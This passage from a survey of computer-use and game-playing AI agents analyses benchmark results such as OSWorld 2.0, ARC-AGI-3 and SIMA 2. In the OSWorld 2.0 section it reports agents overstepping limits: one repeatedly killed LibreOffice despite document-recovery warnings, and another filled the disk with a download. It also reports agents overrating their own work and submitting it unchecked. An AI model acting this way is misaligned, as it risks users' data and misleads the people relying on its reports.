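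Running enough machines for training used to be expensive. In *OSGym*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost to as little as $0.23 per machine per day, partly by having the machines share the unchanged parts of a 24-gigabyte disk. They wrote 244 tasks and had existing agents attempt them on 1,024 machines, which produced 2,863 sessions in about two minutes. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B to imitate these sessions, followed by 200 updates of reinforcement learning, and it reached 56.3% on OSWorld-Verified.

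In OpenCUA, the same starting model reached only 34.8% after training on more than ten times as many recordings. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but Qin and colleagues give no score for the model after imitation alone. Their 244 tasks also follow OSWorld's style and use the same programs, though none is an OSWorld task. The training may therefore have prepared the model much better for OSWorld than for computer use in general.

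Many real tasks have no checking script. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, replaced the script with a vision-language model that looks at the final screenshot and judges whether the agent succeeded. Because the judge makes mistakes, they corrected its verdict $\tilde{r}$, which is 1 or 0, using its error rates on a separate set of tasks:

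$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

Here $e_-$ is the share of failures that the judge passes, and $e_+$ is the share of successes that it misses. If these were 10% and 20%, a pass would earn a reward of 1.29 and a fail −0.14, which makes the average reward equal to the true success rate. With separate training for each operating system, UI-TARS's score on OSWorld rose from 28.3% to 41.8% with raw verdicts and to 43.2% with corrected ones, so most of the gain came from training on the imperfect judge's raw verdicts. The correction only rescales and shifts the rewards, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged.

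### Does the skill spread?

Training on one kind of software often helps with another, at least when the training data is broad. The GroundCUA dataset covers only desktop programs, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it found 89.2% of targets on phone screens and 81.9% on web pages in one test. The strongest competing model scored 90.9% and 85.3%.

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL models on whole tasks. A model trained on 7,000 recordings from Ubuntu, the system that OSWorld uses, had a success rate of 9.8%. One trained on 10,000 recordings from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS reached 18.5%, though part of this gain comes from the extra Ubuntu recordings rather than from transfer between systems. Models trained on one system still did best on tests of that system. Sumyk and Kosovan found a similar limit in reinforcement learning. Training a separate model for each operating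 system gave a success rate of 43.2% on OSWorld, while training a single shared model gave 39.9%.

Commercial systems had the same difficulty with unfamiliar software. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) successfully entered a shopping list in a to-do app in all ten trials, but formatted text correctly in an online HTML editor in only four of ten. OpenAI reported that the agent performed poorly on interfaces that had rarely appeared in its training, and that it also edited text imprecisely.

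Reinforcement learning on a small set of tasks can produce gains that don't spread at all. Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComputerSD*, trained two models on 222 OSWorld tasks, leaving out those that use the Chrome browser or several programs together. They rewarded only the final outcome in one version and tested a remedy in the other:

| Model and training | The 222 trained tasks | Chrome and multi-program tasks | Windows tasks |
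|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before this training | 40.5% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| With outcome rewards | 48.2% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| With the remedy | 47.5% | 27.5% | 24.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B before this training | 47.3% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| With outcome rewards | 52.2% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| With the remedy | 55.7% | 35.4% | 27.8% |

With outcome rewards, both models improved on the tasks they had practised. Three of their four scores on other tasks fell, while Qwen3-VL-8B's score on Windows rose. The falls were tiny, since 1.4 points on the 139 Chrome and multi-program tasks is about two tasks. The results are better evidence that the skill didn't transfer to other tasks than that training made the models worse at them.

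One problem with outcome rewards is that they give every action in an attempt the same credit, including useless clicks in an attempt that happened to succeed. The remedy adds feedback on each step. A second model compares the screens before and after the action, scores the step, and writes advice on what the agent should have done. Du and colleagues then measure how much this advice $g$ changes the probability that the agent's policy $\pi$ gives to each token $y$ it produced, given its history $h$:

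$$\delta = \log \pi(y \mid h, g) - \log \pi(y \mid h)$$

If the advice makes a token more likely, training tends to reinforce that token. This signal is unreliable by itself, since it would have discouraged more than 80% of the tokens in correct steps. The method therefore gives the signal more weight when it agrees with the step's score. Without that weighting, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 36.6% overall on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 37.9% with outcome rewards alone and 39.8% with the full method.

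The remedy improved every score in the table relative to the original models, and the agents used no advice during testing. But the model that wrote the advice had learned how from Kimi K3, a stronger model, so the agents may have indirectly learned some of Kimi K3's skill. Tasks that use several programs also often include programs from the training set, so they are only partly new.

In one experiment in *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller training set, and the failure was clearer. They trained Qwen3-8B on 32 OSWorld tasks, giving it the screen as an accessibility tree. Its reward on those tasks rose steadily, but its accuracy on validation tasks hardly moved. Cao and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too hard for the model. It may also have learned the particular steps that solved those 32 tasks, which would raise its training reward but not its validation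 accuracy.

They had somewhat more success with software repair. Reinforcement learning on 4,500 programming tasks raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights from 24.4% to 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The model also gained 2.5 points on command-line tasks, 1.3 on web research and 1.2 on the websites of WebArena, although it had not trained on any of these. The much smaller gains on untrained tasks fit the scaling law from Apple described earlier, in which the number of different apps in training limits success on new ones.

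### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

The best published scores have risen quickly, though the test and the conditions changed along the way:

| Date | Model | Score | Version of OSWorld | Set-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Original | Accessibility tree, 15 steps | Xie and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | Original | Screen, mouse and keyboard | OpenAI |
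| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Original | Screen, mouse and keyboard | OpenAI |
| Mid-2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | Verified | Screenshots, 50 steps | Wang and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Verified | Screenshots, 100 steps | Wang and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | Screenshots | Yutori |

People scored 72.4% on the original version. Scores on the two versions aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's agent, for example, scored 38.1% on the original but 31.4% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of tasks when allowed 15 steps and 43.9% when allowed 50. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but the overall rise is far too large to be explained by changes in version or step limit.

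Nobody outside the laboratories can work out how much of the 86% came from pretraining. OpenAI describes its agent as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning, but the description omits the amount of data and the score before that training. Open models are only a little easier to analyse. Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL, which already had some training for agent tasks, and their recordings came with reasoning written by Claude.

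Even complete records wouldn't show exactly how much pretraining and action training each contribute, because the two depend on each other. o3's results with a grounding model show the same kind of dependence. o3 completed 23.0% of tasks alone and 50.6% with a small grounding model that couldn't have planned them. The additional 27.6 points required both o3's planning and the grounding model's ability to locate targets on the screen, so they can't be credited to either one.

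## Long computer tasks: errors, memory and recovery

Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on OSWorld-Verified, which consists of short tasks. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, and agents need roughly 30 steps. Paid office work often takes hours, and an error in one field can ruin the whole job.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that errors at different steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

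$$P = p^{\,n}$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 74% of 30-step tasks but only about 4% of 318-step tasks. To complete 74% of the longer tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right, which means making roughly a tenth as many errors. On a test of single steps, that improvement would raise its score by only about 0.9 percentage points.

Like the quadratic error bound discussed earlier, this calculation describes an agent that never recovers from a mistake. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, only the others count:

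$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

With 99% reliability per step and 318 steps, the results are:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 45% |
| 90% | 73% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes does about as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. This estimate leaves out the extra steps that repairs take, and some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, can't be undone.

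Errors also tend to cluster. A misread instruction can spoil every step that depends on it, and an agent that doesn't know a program may fail every task that uses it. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more tasks free of errors than the formula predicts. But an agent that completes a task once may still fail it on another run, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* when they ran agents repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks. Reliability depended on how clearly the instruction specified the task and how much the agent's approach varied between runs.

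### Workflows that take hours

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. To file an expense claim in one workflow, the agent must follow a policy guide, match receipts in an inbox to charges in a bank account, and find the employee's details in an older report. A new email can change the task while the agent is working, and if the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask a simulated user. The evaluator compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. A task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes.

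The best system at release in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions allowed per turn, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

Greater length alone doesn't explain this drop. If it did, the first formula above would predict the long-task scores from the short-task scores. The predictions below assume 30 calls per short task and use the number of calls each model made on the long tasks. The Claude models in this comparison took one action per turn.

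| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Calls per OSWorld 2.0 task | Predicted completion | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 191 | 32% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 318 | 7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 150 | 30% | 13.0% |

The predictions are too high for two models and too low for the third. One reason is that the amount of work per call varies. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, file operations and direct requests to software, where one call can replace many clicks. Opus 4.7 made 597 calls per task instead of 318 when XLANG Lab let it take several actions per turn, yet its completion rate rose to 18.2%.

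Opus 4.8's failed checkpoints were clustered in some of the tasks. Its best run earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. If every checkpoint had an independent 54.8% chance of passing, all 27 would pass less than once in a million tasks. The model actually completed about a fifth of the tasks, and it earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the rest.

Longer tasks were still much harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard page from Snorkel AI, which supported the project, raising Opus 4.7's limit from 300 to 500 steps increased its partial credit from 39.8% to 49.1% but its completion rate only from 13.0% to 13.9%, or one more task.

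### Lost information and missed repairs

XLANG Lab concluded that agents failed more often because they lost track of the task than because they couldn't click or write code, which was seldom the cause. In a purchasing workflow, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old ones. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

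Limited memory makes this worse, because an agent retains only what is in its prompt or notes. XLANG Lab found that agents often kept the task's constraints only in a compressed form of their earlier reasoning. In the expense task, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the right evidence but had lost track of the exact daily allowances and attachments by the time it submitted the claim.

Agents also submitted work without checking it, sometimes after noticing a problem. All the models that XLANG Lab analysed used less than 7% of their budget for recovery and repair combined. These agents left most tasks unfinished, so they evidently missed many mistakes or failed to fix them. The low percentage alone wouldn't prove that they repaired too little, because an agent that makes few mistakes has little to repair.

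Agents sometimes created new risks when they tried to get past an obstacle. In about a third of 216 attempts, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface. One agent repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Another saw that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

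### Two meanings of a score

Agents were further from solving OSWorld 2.0 in the summer of 2026 than reports seemed to show. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, gave Sai, an agent from the company Simular, a "success rate" of 73%, compared with 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three numbers are partial credit, according to a leaderboard that Steel.dev compiles from published results. They are therefore comparable to the 54.8% partial-credit score at release, not to the 20.6% full-completion rate. Epoch AI charts full completion.

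Where both measures are available, the difference is large:

| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Partial credit can't simply be converted into completion. Sai earned more of it than Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks.

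The highest full-completion score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard in early December 2026 is 44.3%, also for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. The page lists both this run and the 31.4% run without explaining the difference. A new release of the test in August changed some tasks and their grading, which might account for it. The runs may also have left out some tasks, since neither score matches a whole number of tasks out of 108. The 20.6% score at release is therefore best compared with a range of 31% to 44%, which is about one and a half to two times as high.

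Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a still higher score for that model, 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the benchmark. The score includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that run offline.

### Following an agent through its subgoals

A test that checks only the final file gives zero both to an agent that fails immediately and to one that fails just before the end. To distinguish them, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which must be completed in order. Human annotators labelled each step of recorded attempts with the subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The labelling took more than 5,000 hours, so the NVIDIA team also tested language models as judges.

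The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the annotators on whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% agreement of a second person. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, marking the targeted subgoal as impossible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. An agent with the same bias would keep searching menus for an option that doesn't exist.

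Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The drop is far smaller than on OSWorld 2.0, although OSWorld-Pro attempts can also run to hundreds of steps. OSWorld-Pro and OSWorld 2.0 differ in grading and in how much information the agent is given. Wang and colleagues excluded tasks with unclear or underspecified goals from OSWorld-Pro, whereas OSWorld 2.0 deliberately hides some of the necessary information in old records and late messages. Agents may therefore find it harder to work out an unstated requirement than to carry out a long list of stated ones.

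The step labels also show problems that outcome scores miss. Wang and colleagues count mistaken clicks among the important failures of the models they tested, whereas XLANG Lab thinks basic control is no longer the obstacle. Different desktops may explain some of the disagreement, because OSWorld-Pro includes 13 graphical interfaces and 19 versions of Linux, many of which look different from the Ubuntu desktop in OSWorld.

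Actions that served no subgoal were another problem. Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 such steps in attempts where it completed every subgoal. A test that checks only the outcome would count these attempts as full successes, but the extra steps cost money and each one could undo finished work. They also resemble the untrained Qwen model's difficulty with declaring a task finished.

### Paid freelance projects

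The Remote Labor Index judges work by the standard of a paying client instead of by checkpoints. Its projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

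Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, the month Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Better harnesses contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. By the time of the Fable 5 test, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents overrated their own work. The critic reviews the result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic approves it or the budget runs out.

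The agents were no less successful on the projects that took professionals longer, which complicates forecasts based on time horizons. They could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Length has little effect on the result because the projects vary so much in kind, whereas all OSWorld 2.0 tasks depend on operating a desktop.

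Checking such work is itself a computer task. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model, and a judge has to open the model to see that it is malformed. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

### Missing knowledge or missing practice?

If telling an agent something would prevent a failure, the agent probably lacked knowledge. Some failures with specialised software fit this description. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, a tutorial added about 20 points on scientific programs. A better manual might not have helped with a failure in OSWorld 2.0, where agents read the dimensions in an engineering drawing correctly but then built a support bracket with the wrong geometry because they lost track of which dimension belonged to which part.

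Failing to check a form before submitting it looks more like a lack of practice. Advice to check one's work is common in written text, and the agent in the expense task had read the rules it then broke. The result with a critic in the Remote Labor Index supports this reading. The worker agent produced better results without further training once another agent pointed out its faults, so it could evidently fix many faults that it had not looked for.

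Clean demonstrations provide little practice of this kind. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) supplies it artificially by generating 12 kinds of plausible error and training a critic to detect them. Some are misreadings of the screen, and others are wrong or inefficient actions taken after reading the screen correctly. Reinforcement learning can teach the same habit more directly by penalising wrong submissions.

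Other failures have more to do with the system around the model. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement moves across a booking page, so its close button is no longer where the screenshot showed it by the time the agent clicks. A faster model would help with this, but more text about websites wouldn't. Forgetting depends on both the model and the system around it. A harness can store notes throughout a task, but the model has to recognise which details it will need hundreds of steps later.

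## Games: using written knowledge and learning unfamiliar rules

Games make it easier than office work does to tell missing knowledge from missing practice, because nobody knows exactly what a model has read about a given office program. NetHack, Pokémon and Minecraft have extensive online guides, so a model pretrained on web text starts with plenty of advice about them. Researchers can also invent a game that no text describes, which a model can learn only by playing.

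### What models know about NetHack and how they play it

In NetHack, the player descends through a dungeon, newly generated for each game, to fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and mastering the game can take people years, even with its wiki. NetHack is the hardest of the six games in *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which tested models with no training on the games. The harness gave the model a written description of its surroundings, the last 16 observations and, for NetHack, a map drawn in text characters, but no navigation tools or notebook.

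Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o made the most progress across the six games, averaging about 32% of the maximum. On NetHack the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 1.6%. This score is an estimated chance of winning, which Paglieri and colleagues based on how often players in a large set of human games won after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. The best attempt by any model reached the third dungeon level.

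Other methods fail at NetHack too, so a score this low doesn't show that written knowledge is useless. Networks trained on billions of examples from the game had made very limited progress, and the strongest agent in 2024 was still a program written by hand.

A short questionnaire says more about knowledge. Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models about mistakes that beginners make, then checked whether the same models made those mistakes in play. Three of the mistakes came up in every model's games. Counting partly correct answers as knowledge, their grades give these totals:

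| Mistake | Models that knew to avoid it | Models that made it | Models that knew and still made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Eating too much | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Taking the first staircase up, which ends the game | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". The gap is clear for rotten food, since every model recognised it as dangerous but most ate it anyway. Ignorance explains more of the staircase failures, because four of the six models that left the dungeon had also given the wrong answer when asked.

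The questions may have hinted at their answers. Asking whether rotten food has any consequences suggests that it does, whereas a model in the middle of a game has to notice that the food is rotten and remember why that matters. But some agents died from overeating even though the prompt reminded them not to overeat.

Agents also explored poorly. In one game, the agent must find a coin in a 40-room house. The house is different each time, so no guide could have fixed this weakness. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. Agents returned to rooms they had already searched and missed others completely. The harness may have made this worse, because a room visited 17 steps earlier was no longer in the prompt.

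Adding images often lowers models' scores. On Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks, GPT-4o scored 33.7% with only a written description and 18.6% when the harness added an image.

### From Pokémon to games newer than the training data

Models from 2026 can finish long games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has completed Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness, so it had to work out its position and any obstacles from the screen. Claude had more help in the public Pokémon run that David Hershey set up in 2025, because his system also gave the model information from the game's internal state. *SIMA 2* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a game-playing agent, contrasts this setup with its own agent's screen-only input. A model that receives its position as text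 can skip much of the perception that GPT-5.6 Sol needed, so the two Pokémon runs can't be compared as tests of the models alone.

GPT-5.6 Sol also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it can't have read a guide to this game in pretraining. It could still draw on guides to the first Slay the Spire, and each card's effect is written on it.

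A model that has read a game's rules may still not improve with practice. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the rulebook, a card database and a map for Earthborne Rangers, another card game. The models played it up to 30 times, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models could experiment in the earlier ones. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert human's 20 out of 21 points.

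### ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test, built by the ARC Prize Foundation, in which the whole task is to learn by trial. It has 135 small games, each with several levels that get progressively harder. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win.

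The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the rest private, in two sets of 55. It tests commercial models on one of these, the semi-private set. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

Scores depend on how quickly the player learns, measured in actions. Let $a_l$ be the number of actions the agent takes to finish level $l$, and $h_l$ the number that a roughly median person took, among those who finished the level on their first encounter with the game. The agent's score for the level is

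$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and zero if it doesn't finish. Squaring the ratio punishes trial and error severely, since an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

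The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on easy ones. Suppose an agent completes the first three of five levels. It takes as many actions as the human on the first level and twice as many on the other two. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and its game score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 15, or 15%. The final result is the average over all games.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public set.

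When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on the same semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize ran both tests itself. The 62.7% comes from its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The 99.9%, also reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense older material when the conversation gets too long.

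OpenAI had shown in July why this matters. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn from a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 43 screens, fewer than the 50 actions a person needs for some levels. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

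Astra's results at different reasoning settings fit this explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, more thinking per step generally helped a lot, probably because the model had to keep reconstructing what it had already worked out. With the Provider Adapter, more thinking made almost no difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the adapter's gain there probably comes from a better record of the game so far.

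Neither harness contains a rule or strategy for any of the games, so the ability to infer rules and plan with them must be in the model. The harness does determine whether the model still has its conclusions at the next step, because Astra's weights stay fixed and it loses some of what it has learned when the harness discards part of the context.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July experiment but scored only 38.3%, even though it played the easier public games. Most of the increase from 38.3% to 99.9% is due to the newer model, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right.

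Which score is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with the Standard harness, and that a shared interface allows a clean comparison between companies. But the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had just been thinking, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to their conditions. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the test, accepts general-purpose settings as long as they are open to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3.

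ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a more general harness, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% on the official one. Some of that gain may reflect a good fit to those 25 games, which anyone can study.

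### How Astra learned, and what text contributed

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even once they could solve the games.

The model's notes show part of its method. In one game it invented a shorthand for the moving parts and wrote plans such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered list of changes to mechanisms it had named by colour. In a separate trial that let it run code, it built a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols, added rules for combat, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Both methods turn an unfamiliar game into code or something close to it, which pretraining covers very well.

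This makes it plausible that text pretraining contributed a lot, but we can't tell how much from the scores. OpenAI attributes Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Its training may also have included similar games. The foundation warned at launch that developers could generate lookalike games in bulk and train on them, and it suspected something similar had already happened with its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Those tests use grids of coloured cells, which models receive as numbers. Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned colours.

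The newest results, from November 2026, are higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't name the harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows either kind. The list gives GPT-6 99.95%, in line with Astra's result on the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores probably come from harnesses of that kind too.

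Weaker models on the same list show that the ability to solve static puzzles doesn't automatically carry over to learning by trial and error. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model must infer a rule that explains a few completed examples, without exploring.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
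| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on the two older tests but are 70 points apart on the interactive one. Different harnesses could explain some of that gap, but Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so a poor harness alone is unlikely to explain a score below 3%.

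### Training on some games and testing on others

ARC-AGI-3 games change only when the player acts, whereas three-dimensional games run in real time and are controlled with a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* measured how well Google's Gemini models play such games without action training. On tasks from ten virtual worlds, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, after considerable work on the prompts to get properly formatted actions. The DeepMind team concludes that this kind of competence does not emerge from current pretraining on language and images. That seems right for these models, though a test that also requires quick reactions will understate a model's knowledge.

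The team then trained Flash-Lite to play in seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments. The resulting agent, also called SIMA 2, takes the screen as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements as text. Most of the training data came from people. In one set-up, a player acted freely and described the actions afterwards. In another, one person gave live instructions and a second carried them out, so that each instruction caused the actions that followed.

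Recordings of play contain no reasoning, so the team used Gemini Pro to write it for a small set of good examples, much as OpenCUA used Claude for its desktop recordings. The team also mixed in ordinary pretraining data to preserve Gemini's existing abilities, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check.

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, in the games it had trained on, and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. Fighting remained difficult, partly because it takes split-second control.

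Two other games, Minecraft and ASKA, tested whether the practice carried over. Gemini had certainly read a great deal about Minecraft, but far less text exists about ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least one attempt in 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. People who knew video games but had never played these two succeeded on their first attempts at roughly 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. DeepMind describes SIMA 2's initial performance as approaching theirs. When people failed, it was more often because they ran out of time, whereas the agent's failures were more often due to poor exploration, the same weakness that Paglieri and colleagues saw in 2024.

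Practice on some games carried over to new ones, but much better when the agent was built on a pretrained language model. SIMA 1 had also practised on a range of games. It used pretrained image encoders but learned language from scratch, and in ASKA it could do little beyond opening the map or picking up an object beside it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because SIMA 2 also had newer data and reinforcement learning.

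Instructions of a kind absent from the action data provide better evidence of transfer from language. SIMA 2 trained on gameplay with only English instructions, yet it followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and walked there. It also interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. The agent learned how to walk and chop from gameplay, but it could interpret these requests because of Gemini's earlier training. In The Gunk, an adventure game it had not trained on, the agent read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the mouse button to use a new tool.

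SIMA 2's training also lowered the original Gemini model's score by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on graduate-level science questions. The paper calls this a minor regression, but losing a fifth of the science score is more than minor. Other robot and game agents trained only on actions have fared worse, losing the ability to hold a conversation.

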